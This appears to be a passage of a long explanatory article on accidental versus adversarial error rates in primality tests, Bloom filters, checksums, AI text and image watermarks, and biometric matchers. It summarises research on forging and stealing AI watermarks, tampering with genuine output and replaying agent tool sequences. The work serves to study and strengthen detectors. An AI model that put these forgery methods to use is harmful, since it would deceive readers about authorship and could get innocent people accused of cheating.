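GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, drew from the full range of bases, but its random-number generator started from the same state for every test, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. An attacker could therefore try specially built composites on their own computers until one passed. With 15 rounds, the minimum GMP recommended, about one in a billion of them should pass. The researchers also chose a form for x that made prime pairs more common and got past an extra check in GMP. A single search, which took 33,885 core-hours, or about a day and a half on 872 processor cores, produced a 1,024-bit composite that GMP would accept every time.

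A bad primality test does not always make the encryption built on it vulnerable. OpenSSL required both q and p = 2q + 1 to be prime in Diffie–Hellman, which rules out a composite q of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1) because p is then always divisible by 3. Another library, Botan, was more vulnerable because its weaker setting ran only six rounds, so a malicious q passed with probability 1/4,096. If the software silently rejects bad numbers, a server can keep sending them and would have a 63% chance of success within 4,096 attempts.

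### The repairs

Cryptographers had long understood the difference between random and adversarial inputs, but programmers using the libraries often could not tell which kind a default setting was meant for. Botan's function let the caller specify whether the number was random, and the documentation for the Go programming language warned against using its test on numbers an adversary may have crafted, but such precautions were unusual.

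Several libraries changed after the researchers contacted their developers. WolfSSL adopted pseudorandom bases, and Botan added rounds and a second kind of test, but GMP, Mini-GMP and Cryptlib had not changed when the paper appeared. An update to *Prime and Prejudice* reported vulnerabilities in Apple's cryptographic libraries. Google's version of OpenSSL now uses more rounds for primes it receives than for primes it generates, as described in BoringSSL's *Split BN_prime_checks into two constants for generation and validation*. According to its current manual page, *BN_GENERATE_PRIME*, OpenSSL runs at least 64 rounds when checking a number, for a false-positive rate of at most 2^(−128), and at least 128 rounds for numbers above 2,048 bits. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson designed a test that takes only the number as input, so a programmer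 can't choose too few rounds.

A rate of 2^(−128) assumes an ideal computer. *Too good to be true* (2016) points out that a real one may fail at any time, whatever the mathematics guarantees about each round. The true rate of wrong answers is therefore probably higher, but an attacker can't exploit these failures by designing a better composite.

Albrecht and colleagues mainly recommended another test, Baillie–PSW, which combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a different kind of check, the Lucas test. It takes about as long as three Miller–Rabin rounds. Nobody has found a composite that passes, and none exists below 2^64, but the mathematician Carl Pomerance has argued that there are probably infinitely many. Since the test involves no randomness, any such composite would pass every time. The test's security depends on nobody knowing such a number, which is a weaker kind of assurance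 than the bound of 4^(−t). LibreSSL's *BN generate prime* describes running Baillie–PSW followed by Miller–Rabin rounds.

A fixed test can also be free of errors. Gary Miller's original version of the test tries every base up to a limit that is high enough if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was a conjecture until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Rubinstein (2026) checked the proof by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, so Miller's test is now certain to be right. But for a 2,048-bit number it usually needs about four million bases, so testing 64 random ones remains far more practical.

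### Bloom filters under attack

Unlike Miller–Rabin, which makes a new random choice for every test, a Bloom filter makes its random choices once and keeps them, so an attacker has time to learn about them.

The filter has a row of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions that each assign an item to a position in the row. To add an item, the program sets its k positions to 1. To look an item up, the program checks those k positions and accepts the item if all of them are 1. The program also accepts an item that nobody added if other items have set all of its positions to 1.

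The usual error formula assumes that the positions are random. Each of the k × n settings made by n items misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/m, so the bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), or about e^(−kn/m). An unlisted item needs k bits that are all 1, which gives a false-positive rate of about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

Storing a million email addresses in 14.4 million bits with 10 hash functions sets about half the bits to 1. The false-positive rate is then about (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,000.

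Even without an attacker, some items are false positives much more often than the formula's average, as Almeida (2020) shows in *A Case for Partitioned Bloom Filters*. If two of an item's ten positions coincide, only nine bits have to be 1, which doubles its risk. The same item may have this higher risk in many filters that use the same hash functions. Partitioned filters give each function its own section of the row, so an item's positions can't coincide.

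In *The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters*, Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015) demonstrated attacks on the web crawler Scrapy, the spam filter Dablooms and the caching program Squid. They blamed designers for always choosing the filter's size and number of hash functions for the average case.

An attacker who can add items to the Bloom filter picks ones whose positions are all still 0. Each of these items sets ten new bits, while ordinary items often land on bits that are already 1. After a million such items, 10 million of the 14.4 million bits are 1, or 69% instead of 50%. The false-positive rate for everyone else's items rises to 0.69^10, or about 2.6%, which is 26 times the designed rate. The attacker can find these items easily if the hash functions are public. Even when almost all of the million have been added, about one candidate in 140,000 still qualifies.

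A designer can prepare for this by minimising the rate under attack, (kn/m)^k, instead of the usual formula. The best k is then m/(e × n), or about 5 in this example. With 5 hash functions, the false-positive rate is about 0.5% under attack and about 0.2% otherwise. Compared with the k that minimises the usual formula, this doubles the number of accidental errors but cuts the number under attack to a fifth.

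An attacker who can only look items up, but who knows the hash functions and the bits, can try items on their own computer until they find one whose ten positions are all 1. This takes about 1,000 tries. Strong cryptographic hash functions don't prevent it, because a half-full row accepts about one item in 1,000 however the program computes the positions.

### The need for one-way functions

An attacker who cannot see the filter's bits or hash functions has to send queries and watch the answers. Naor and Yogev asked whether any filter can withstand this. In their definition, the attacker may send t queries, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, and must then name an unlisted item it has not yet queried. The filter is resilient if it accepts that item with probability at most ε.

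They proved that such filters depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptography needs these functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. If they don't, an efficient attacker can defeat any filter that uses less memory than a complete list. After a number of queries proportional to m/ε₀², where ε₀ is the filter's lowest error rate, the attacker can name a new false positive with a probability as close to 1 as they like. For the filter of a million addresses, m/ε₀² is about 14 trillion, so the theorem mainly limits what designers can prove and is less of a practical threat.

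If one-way functions exist, designers can build a resilient filter. Before adding an item or looking it up, the program applies a pseudorandom permutation, a reversible scrambling that depends on a secret key. The scrambled items look random to anyone without the key, so a spammer who has found a hundred addresses that the filter wrongly accepts can't use them to predict another.

The repair works only while the key stays secret, so it suits a company's server better than software that runs on users' phones. It also leaves the hundred addresses usable, because the definition counts only new false positives. *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* looks for filters that change the stored summary when a mistake is detected, which keeps the false-positive rate low even when someone is trying to cause many errors. In *Bet-or-Pass*, Naor and Oved have since examined what a resilient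 filter should guarantee, including how its false positives should be distributed.

### Checksums and cryptographic hashes

Some detectors, such as checksums, use neither fresh randomness nor a secret. A checksum is a short code that a program stores or sends with a file to reveal whether the file has changed. CRC-32, the 32-bit checksum used in ZIP files and Ethernet networks, is excellent at detecting errors caused by noise on a cable. It catches every error confined to 32 consecutive bits and misses about 1 in 4.3 billion random corruptions.

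The checksum gives no protection against forgery. Flipping a given bit of a file always flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever the rest of the file contains. A forger can therefore alter the file, note which checksum bits are now wrong, and calculate which of 32 spare bits in the file to flip to correct them. This means solving 32 simple equations, which a computer does almost instantly. NeuralHash has a looser form of the same weakness, since the effects of separate changes to a picture roughly add up.

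A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to prevent people from constructing files with matching codes. SHA-1 gives two unrelated files the same code with a probability of about 1 in 2^160, and finding a matching pair by guessing alone would take around 2^80 attempts. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 code. They needed about 2^63 computations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than guessing. Their result did not change the probability of an accidental match, which is still about 1 in 2^160.

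A scanner with a list of SHA-1 codes would still be safe from forged matches with entries already on the list, because the collision did not make it possible to match a given file's code. But an attacker who could get a new entry added could make two files with the same code, submit the illegal one to the list and circulate the harmless one.

### Security as human ignorance

SHA-1 always had collisions, and it was secure only in the sense that nobody knew one. The theorems Rogaway prefers suit this kind of security because they give a procedure for turning a forger's method into a collision.

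His first example is a digital signature, which proves who approved a message. Software usually computes the message's hash code and signs only the code. Suppose a forger has obtained some genuine signatures and then produces a valid one for a new message. If the new message has the same code as one of the signed messages, the forger has revealed a collision. Otherwise the forger has signed a new code, and has broken the underlying signature method. Rogaway's theorem turns this into a sum:

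chance of forging ≤ chance of finding a collision + chance of breaking the underlying method.

The first term on the right is for a program that runs the forger's method and looks for a collision in its output. Anyone who can forge signatures can therefore run that program or its counterpart for the underlying method, so people who trust both the hash and the underlying method have reason to trust the combination.

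Rogaway expects readers to find something fishy here, because he never defines when a fixed hash function is secure. He answers that theorems with concrete numbers never include an absolute definition of security, and that his version still tells people something useful about the present. If nobody learns to factor huge numbers for a hundred years, a signature scheme that provably depends on factoring is safe for that long.

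Guarantees of this kind last only until someone finds a better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack found by AI that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these "have always existed".

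No such discovery can overturn Miller–Rabin's error bound of 4^(−t), because the bound is a theorem about random bases and does not depend on what attackers know. In practice, though, libraries get their bases from a cryptographic random-number generator, and an attacker who learned to predict its output could construct composites that pass the test, as the researchers did for GMP.

### Why pictures are harder than primes

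The Miller–Rabin bound is possible because "prime" has an exact definition and every odd composite has many bases that reveal it as composite. An image scanner is meant to match pictures that resemble one another, but nobody has an exact definition of resemblance from which to prove anything about every pair of pictures that should not match.

Random choices can still protect part of a perceptual hash. Suppose that a scanner replaced NeuralHash's 96 fixed planes with 96 new random ones for each check, drawn after it received the picture, and compared the picture's arrow with the stored arrow of one listed image. If the arrows are θ degrees apart, their codes agree on all 96 bits with probability

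(1 − θ/180)^96.

For arrows at least 60 degrees apart, this probability is at most 1 in 8 × 10^16, no matter who chose the picture. An attacker could no longer prepare a picture to match one fixed code.

But the bound applies to arrows, and the neural network that turns pictures into arrows is still fixed. An attacker with white-box access can use the network's gradients to move a harmless picture's arrow towards the target's arrow. When the arrows are two degrees apart, their codes match about a third of the time, and at a tenth of a degree they match about 95% of the time. This attack might require altering the picture more heavily than the published attack on NeuralHash did, but the formula doesn't limit how easy it can be. Limiting that would require proving that pictures with nearby arrows always look alike.

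A scanner that matched cryptographic hashes instead of looking for resemblance would avoid the problem but be easy to evade. Developers who plant the mark their detector looks for, as with AI watermarks, have more freedom because they can define a match exactly and make that definition depend on a secret key.

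## Watermarks on AI output

An AI watermark is a hidden pattern that a company plants in its model's output so that a detector can recognise the output. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI use the SynthID watermark on images from their models. Anthropic has added a watermark to the text its Claude models write, to comply with the EU's AI Act. A false positive could get a student accused of cheating, or make an authentic photograph look AI-generated.

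A text watermark can have a false-positive rate below one in a trillion. Unlike Apple's figure, this rate can hold even for text written to fool the detector, but the guarantee no longer applies once the writer has seen watermarked text.

### Counting green tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to mark text by biasing this choice, and researchers still test new attacks on their scheme. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of attacks on text watermarks, describes how the scheme works. At each step, a function uses a secret key and one or more preceding tokens to label part of the vocabulary green and the rest red, so the colours change as the text goes on. The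 program then raises the scores of the green tokens, which makes the model more likely to pick them.

A bias of 2, a common setting, multiplies the probability of each green token relative to the red ones by e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 50% probability, they rise to 88%. If the model was 99% sure of a red token, the green ones together rise only from 1% to 7%, so a passage with few real choices carries little of the watermark.

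The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the colours again and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, and G of the T tokens in a text are green, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what one would expect by chance. For 200 tokens and a vocabulary that is half green, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07. A text with 150 green tokens has a z of about 7.1. The chance of getting at least 150 heads in 200 coin tosses is about 1 in 2.4 trillion, and 150 is the lowest count for which it is below one in a trillion. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would need only 117.

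### Text written without the key

This calculation treats the colours as coin tosses, which is reasonable because the key is random. If the key is drawn after a 200-token text is fixed, and no two-token sequence occurs twice in the text, each token is green with probability 1/2 and the colours are practically independent. This holds no matter who wrote the text or why. A malicious writer who knows all of the detector's code but nothing about the key has the same 1 in 2.4 trillion chance of triggering a false positive as anyone else. So does a student whose style happens to resemble AI writing, which is a big advantage over detectors that judge style. The guarantee assumes that nobody without the key can distinguish the function's colours from coin tosses, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

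The company keeps the same key for a long time, so a writer seeking a false match could submit one text after another and look at the verdicts, but this helps little. Until the first match, every answer is "no match", so the writer could have drawn up the whole list of texts in advance. If each text has a chance p of matching, N attempts succeed with probability at most N × p. If p is 1 in 2.4 trillion, a million attempts have at most a 1 in 2.4 million chance of producing a match. The Bloom filter produced a false match after about a thousand queries only because its error rate, 1 in 1,000, was so much higher. A detector that reported the score z would be easier to fool, because the writer could change one word at a time and keep the changes that raised the score.

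### Repeated phrases

The calculation fails when a text repeats itself. Suppose a text consists of a 20-token phrase repeated ten times. A token gets the same colour whenever it follows the same neighbour, so the text is equivalent to only about 20 coin tosses instead of 200. The green count reaches 150 whenever 15 of those 20 tokens are green, which happens about 1 time in 48, but a detector using the ordinary formula would report odds of trillions to one. A malicious writer could exploit this without knowing anything about the key, since about one in 48 such texts would be flagged as watermarked. Song lyrics, forms and computer code also contain repetition, so the same error can occur without malicious intent.

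The remedy is to count each combination of token and context only once. The SynthID detector that Li and colleagues tested skips contexts repeated within the same text. This doesn't help with phrases that recur in different documents, though. If a law firm's standard disclaimer happens to be unusually green under the current key, it will be just as green in every letter the firm sends. With a threshold of 1%, about one disclaimer in a hundred would match by accident, and it would match every time until the key changed.

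### What a detected mark means

According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID chooses each token through a small tournament between candidates, rather than by favouring a green list. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities, and the key and the preceding words determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner has a 1 three quarters of the time if the candidates are different tokens, but only half of the time if they are the same token, as in text without this watermark. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton has reached the word "Principia" and only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark cannot affect the choice.

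The same arithmetic applies here, with 1s in place of green tokens. Anthropic's explanation gives no false-positive rate and does not discuss forgery, but it mentions that confidence grows with the length of the passage. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and warns that people may alter marked text or combine it with other material.

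A watermark can also mislead readers when the detector is right. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so its translation of a human author's article carries a genuine watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press offices that use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could give them an AI watermark. Light proofreading usually changes too few words for the mark to register. No published error rate covers these cases, because they aren't false positives. The detector correctly identifies Claude's involvement, but the reader wrongly concludes that Claude was the author.

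### Unforgeability

The guarantee for text written without the key says nothing about a writer who has watermarked text to study, and the company supplies such text to all of its customers. To withstand them, a watermark needs a stronger property, usually called unforgeability or forgery resistance. Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, define it by the following probability, for an attacker who sees N watermarked outputs and then produces a text x:

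Pr[the company did not issue x, and the detector accepts x].

The watermark resists forgery if this probability stays small. The guarantee from the previous calculation covers only N = 0.

A watermark that is nearly impossible to forge without seeing any outputs (N = 0) can be easy to forge after seeing one (N = 1). Suppose a company ended every output with the same secret 12-digit number. Someone who had never seen an output would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing the number, but after seeing one, they could copy the number onto any text. The false-positive rate for everyone else's text would still be one in a trillion.

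Green lists leak more slowly. Suppose a model would normally choose "overcast" and "grey" equally often after a certain word, but "overcast" is green there and "grey" is red. With a bias of 2, the model chooses "overcast" 88% of the time, and anyone who collects enough of its text can notice the preference without the key. The detector relies on these preferences, so a stronger watermark is also easier to learn.

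Designers can make the colour lists harder to learn by having the colours depend on several preceding tokens instead of one, since each list then appears less often. But changing one word then affects the colours of more of the words that follow, so ordinary editing removes the watermark faster. Perceptual hashes have the same conflict between resisting forgery and surviving edits. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), treats the two as separate goals.

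### Forged text

In 2024, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that an attacker could learn a green-list watermark by comparing how often tokens appear in watermarked and ordinary text, and then forge it. They called this watermark stealing. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on four versions of the green-list scheme, making 100 forgeries for each, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detector accepted at most 1% of these forgeries, but 98% to 100% of those made with a different method, DE-MARK. It accepted none of the ordinary texts in either case.

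DE-MARK queried the watermarked model and used its scores for candidate tokens, while the older method used only previously collected text. Its forgeries were also often poor. Counting only those that a grading model rated acceptable lowered the success rate to between 47% and 64%, which would still be enough for an attacker who can discard the bad ones.

In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker much less information. It had no access to the key, scores or detector, only 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked text and a watermarked paraphrase of it. They used these pairs to train a small language model to paraphrase the way the watermarked model does, then tested it on 400 unmarked texts. They counted a forgery as successful if the detector accepted it and it kept roughly the original meaning.

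On the green-list scheme the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time, hardly better than the 57.0% of an older method that needed 10,000 pairs. The result was more surprising on PF, a scheme that on average leaves the model's choices unchanged and should therefore be harder to learn. The older method succeeded only 6.0% of the time on PF, and the new one 62.0%. The 62.0% figure is unstable, because in a separate comparison the success rate was about 21% with 50 pairs, 61% with 100 and 25% with 200. Even a 21% success rate is far too high for a watermark meant to serve as evidence.

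Setting a stricter threshold is a poor way to stop forgers, because z grows with the square root of a text's length. A forger who can make a given share of tokens green can double z by making the text four times as long. The last column of the table shows how long the forger's text must be to pass each threshold, relative to the first row.

| False-positive rate | Green tokens needed out of 200 | Length of text a forger needs |
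|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 117 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 134 | about 4 times as long |
| 1 in a trillion | 150 | about 9 times as long |

Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten billion only forces the forger to write nine times as much. The company's own texts also have to be nine times as long to be detected. A forger can pass the strictest threshold with just 200 tokens without knowing all the colours, because picking a green token at half of the positions and guessing at the rest gives 150 green tokens on average.

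### Forged images

Many image watermarks hide a message of, say, 256 bits in the pixels. If the message is random and secret, each bit the detector reads from an unrelated picture has a 50% chance of matching the message, whatever the picture shows. A detector that requires at least 184 of the 256 bits to match would accept any given unrelated picture with a probability below one in a trillion. This guarantee is as strong as the one for text, but it also fails once the attacker has seen a marked picture.

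Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, showed in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* that one watermarked picture can be enough to forge the watermark on others. They trained a neural network to score clean photographs higher than photographs with artificial patterns added, without using any real watermarks in training. They then used the network to estimate which part of a marked picture was the watermark, and added that part to other pictures.

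They tested four watermarks on 100 pictures each. For MBRS, an average of 83% of the bits came through, or about 212 of 256. That is far above the 184 bits that the strict detector would require, though an average does not show how often the mark would pass. The share was 100% for CIN, which hides only 32 bits, and 83% for Video Seal. TrustMark resisted best, at 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspect that this is because both adding and reading its mark depend heavily on the picture. Video Seal also fits its mark to the picture, but reading the mark mostly doesn't depend on the picture. They recommend training detectors to reject a mark that comes from a different picture.

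Some image generators build a picture from tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, and can use green-list watermarks. In *CHORD*, Fu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested forgeries of two such watermarks. For each, the attacker studied 500 marked images, then tried to add the mark to 300 unmarked ones. With both detectors set to a 1% false-positive rate, the ClusterMark detector accepted 96.3% of the forgeries, and the detector for CHORD, the researchers' own design, accepted 2.0%.

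ClusterMark sorts the 16,384 tokens into 64 groups and gives each group a single colour, so an attacker has only 64 colours to learn for each list. CHORD colours tokens individually, using a neural network whose input is an average of the preceding 32 tokens. That average changes little when someone compresses or rotates the image, but it differs from one image to the next, so there is no fixed list to learn. Six successes out of 300 is close to the three expected by chance. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack, which the designers chose, and they have not proved that a better attack would fail.

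### Small edits to genuine output

An attacker can also change a few words in a real watermarked text, which researchers call piggyback spoofing. Adding "not" to a piece of medical advice may reverse its meaning while leaving nearly all of the watermark in place. The watermark can survive larger changes too. Suppose an attacker replaces 20 scattered tokens in a 200-token text that has 150 green tokens. If each token's colour depends on the token before it, this redraws about 40 colours, of which 20 will be green on average. The other 160 tokens still include about 120 green ones, so the total falls only to about 140. An unmarked text of the same length would have about a 1 in 130 million chance of reaching that count.

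Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard*, tested whether watermarks could reveal such tampering. They scored each scheme by the probability that it ranks a tampered text as more suspicious than an untampered one, so 0.5 is chance. On news articles from one model, the green-list scheme scored 0.51, SynthID 0.58, and their own scheme, DualGuard, 0.93. DualGuard uses two watermark signals that agree on harmless text and disagree on harmful text, which lets it detect when a harmless text has been turned into a harmful one. But it caught only 35% of the tampered articles at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 82% at a rate of 10%. This is accurate enough to help decide which texts to examine more closely, but not nearly accurate enough to clear a company of having produced a harmful text.

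### Several keys

Aremu and colleagues describe a defence against forgery in which the company picks one of K keys at random for each response, and accepts a text as its own only if exactly one key detects a watermark. A forger who learns from responses made with different keys picks up a blend of all their patterns, so the forged text will often set off several keys or none.

They prove a limit on the forger's success, assuming that the forger can't tell which responses share a key and that the keys detect a forged text independently and with equal probability. If that probability is q, exactly one key detects the text with probability

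K × q × (1 − q)^(K−1).

This probability is highest when q = 1/K, where it equals (1 − 1/K)^(K−1). The limit holds however many responses the forger has seen, which most defences cannot guarantee. But the limit is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it stays above about 37% no matter how many keys the company uses. A forger could therefore succeed on more than a third of attempts without contradicting the theorem. Real forgers may succeed less often, but the proof gives a much weaker guarantee than the one-in-a-trillion figure that applies to people who have seen no responses.

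### Watermarks that nobody can learn

Cryptography offers a more ambitious way to stop attackers from learning the pattern. Many image generators start from random noise, a list of thousands of positive and negative numbers, and gradually turn it into a picture. In some watermarks, a pseudorandom code sets the signs of these numbers, while their sizes stay random. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient program can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key, even after examining many of them. Designers call such a watermark undetectable, although the company can detect it with the key.

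This rules out attacks that work by learning the pattern, but a forger can copy a pattern without learning it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reject and Report* that anyone with a similar image generator can run it backwards on a single marked picture and recover roughly the noise that picture was made from. A new picture made from the same noise carries the same watermark, whatever it shows. A forger can also alter a real photograph until running the generator backwards on it gives that noise, which makes the photograph look AI-generated to a watermark detector.

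Tripwire-WM uses the sizes of the numbers to store an encrypted summary of what the picture shows. If a detector finds the company's watermark but the summary doesn't match the picture, it rejects the picture and reports a forgery. Most detectors would label a rejected forgery as unmarked, so the company would never learn that someone was attacking its watermark.

Wang and colleagues prove both that adding the summary keeps the watermark undetectable and that there is a limit on how often errors in reading it cause a false alarm. They don't prove that forgeries fail, but in their experiments Tripwire-WM accepted none of the altered photographs and at most 1.8% of the new pictures made from copied noise, even when the forger used the company's own generator. An earlier defence, SemBind, accepted up to 55.0% of the altered photographs and up to 46.2% of the new pictures. Tripwire-WM still accepted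 at least 99% of genuine pictures.

These results are very good, but a forger who succeeds 1.8% of the time still does 18,000 times better than chance, because the detector's false-positive rate on unmarked pictures was one in a million. The results also depend on keeping the network that writes the summaries secret and preventing forgers from querying the detector. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no cryptographic argument supports the secrecy of that network, as one does for the watermark's key.

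Digital signatures, like cryptographic hashes, give stronger protection against forgery but are easy to get rid of. Claude attaches a signed note to the image files it produces, and forging one would require breaking the signature method or obtaining Anthropic's signing key. But the note is part of the file's metadata, so a screenshot removes it, and re-saving the picture or converting it to another format can too.

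### Replaying genuine output

The defences against copying tie a mark to the content it came with, but they can't stop someone from reusing the content itself. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AI agents, which carry out tasks by choosing one tool after another. Their watermark is in the agent's choice of tools, so the owner can recognise a sequence of actions as that agent's work.

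An earlier kind of design let attackers forge sequences of new actions every time. Ji and colleagues used a secret key to sort actions into groups. This reduced the attackers' success rate to about 21% with a coarser sorting and 1.2% with a finer one, close to the 1% false-positive rate. They also proved that an attacker can't predict the mark for an action in a group they haven't observed. But with the coarser sorting, about 98% of new actions fell into groups the attacker had already observed, so the proof didn't apply to them. The low success rate with the finer sorting is therefore mainly an experimental result.

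Attackers did far better when they chained together steps they had seen the agent take. The detector accepted these new sequences between 76% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. For one model, it accepted them more often than the owner's genuine sequences, at 95% against 92%. The key doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker never has to predict a mark. Ji and colleagues report this as an unsolved problem.

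They don't count copying a whole sequence as forgery, since the owner's agent did produce it and the detector is right to accept it. The same reasoning applies to text, and it leaves an easy way to harm someone. A student could ask Claude for an essay and hand it in under a classmate's name. The watermark would be genuine, and a low false-positive rate would make the accusation look stronger. The watermark couldn't clear the classmate, because it contains no information about who asked for the essay.

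## Reporting two rates, as biometric testing does

The watermark experiments measured how often each detector accepted ordinary text or pictures and how often it accepted forgeries. Makers of detectors could publish both rates, instead of using the first in place of the second, so that readers could use whichever fits their situation. Biometric testing, which evaluates software that recognises people by their fingerprints, faces or irises, already reports both kinds of rate.

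### Zero-effort impostors

A fingerprint reader compares a new print with a stored one, called a template, and reports a match if the two are similar enough. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match. Testers measure it by comparing many people's prints with one another's templates. Each of these people is a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents their own finger or face without trying to imitate anyone, so the false match rate is an accidental rate.

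The international vocabulary for biometrics no longer calls these comparisons "impostor trials". The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, quotes the reason in its rulebook, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025): the trials "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors".

Apple words its figures for unlocking phones with similar care. Its *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the probability that "a random person in the population could unlock" a user's device at less than 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, the fingerprint reader, and less than 1 in 1 million for Face ID. Enrolling five fingers raises the Touch ID figure to as much as 1 in 10,000, and enrolling a second appearance raises the Face ID figure to as much as 1 in 500,000. Each addition gives a stranger another chance to match, just as a longer list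 in an image scanner gives an image more chances.

Apple warns that false matches are more likely for twins, for siblings who look like the user and for children under 13. A thief who picks a victim they resemble would also be more likely to match than a random person, even without further effort. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured this effect in its Remote Identity Validation Rally tests. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher for demographically similar people than for people paired at random. At that ratio, a rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 900.

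### Fake fingers and masks

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor an object or recording meant to deceive it, such as a silicone finger, a mask or a video of the victim. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a separate measure for these attacks, the impostor attack presentation accept rate. This attack success rate is the share of attacks using one kind of fake that the whole system accepts.

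Testers calculate the acceptance rate separately for each kind of fake because attackers can choose the kind that works best. Suppose a fingerprint reader rejects every fake finger made from five materials but accepts 30% of those made from a sixth. Its average acceptance rate over the six materials is 5%, but an attacker who knows about the sixth will succeed 30% of the time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits both rates in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better against zero-effort impostors in every demographic group, and recommend that a system accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks. The required false match rate was previously 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, and a draft of the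 new guidelines would have allowed up to 15% of attacks to succeed.

The recommended limit for attacks is 700 times the limit for accidental matches, and the gap matters more when people can try repeatedly. NIST lets a system that detects presentation attacks allow ten failed attempts in a row before it has to slow the user down, and 100 before it has to turn off biometric login. The table shows the chance of at least one success for a system exactly at the recommended limits for attacks and accidental matches, if the attempts are independent.

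| Attempts | Zero-effort impostor | Attacker with a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.9% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because a fake finger that fails once is likely to fail again. Even so, a 7% limit is too high for a biometric check to protect an account by itself. NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device, such as the user's own phone, partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

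### The most successful single input

Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, expressed the difference between the two rates mathematically. They considered an attacker who knows exactly how the matching software works but nothing about the victim's finger or face. This attacker does best by finding an input that matches as many people as possible. Biometric researchers call such an input a wolf.

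Write s for an input and t for a user's template. The accidental rate is an average over both:

average over people's samples s, and over templates t, of Pr[s matches t].

The wolf attack probability replaces the first average with a maximum over every possible input, including artificial ones:

maximum over all inputs s of (average over templates t of Pr[s matches t]).

Suppose a system has ten users, and testers try one fingerprint from each of ten other people on it. Nine of the prints match nobody and one matches three users. The accidental rate is 3 matches in 100 comparisons, or 3%. But anyone who copies the one successful print can impersonate three of the ten users, so the wolf attack probability is at least 30%.

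The wolf attack probability averages over users, and one input rarely matches them all, so it can distinguish good detectors from bad ones in a way that the error rate on the worst input cannot. Apple's scanner had no such variation between users to average over, because every phone would have carried the same list.

Une and colleagues calculated the probability that a simple fingerprint matcher accepts a forged print. The matcher looks for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and assigns each one of 400 positions and one of four directions. In their example, a template has 40 minutiae, and the matcher accepts a print if at least 25 of them agree in both position and direction. A forged print with 40 random minutiae is accepted with probability 2^(−111).

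The researchers then put a minutia at each of the 400 positions. Every minutia in the template has a partner in the right place, so only the direction has to match by chance. Each direction matches with probability 1/4, so the probability that at least 25 of the 40 match is 2^(−21), or about 1 in 2 million. The forgery is 2^90 times more likely to succeed, although no real finger looks like it. A check that rejected prints with too many minutiae would stop this forgery.

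A finger-vein matcher did even worse. It labelled each of 4,800 pixels as vein, background or ambiguous, and counted a mismatch only where one picture had vein and the other had background. A picture made entirely of ambiguous pixels has no mismatches with anyone, so it matches every user at every threshold, and the wolf attack probability is 1 however low the accidental rate. This result applies only to the matching step. The researchers did not find a picture that would also get through the earlier vein-extraction step.

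### MasterPrints

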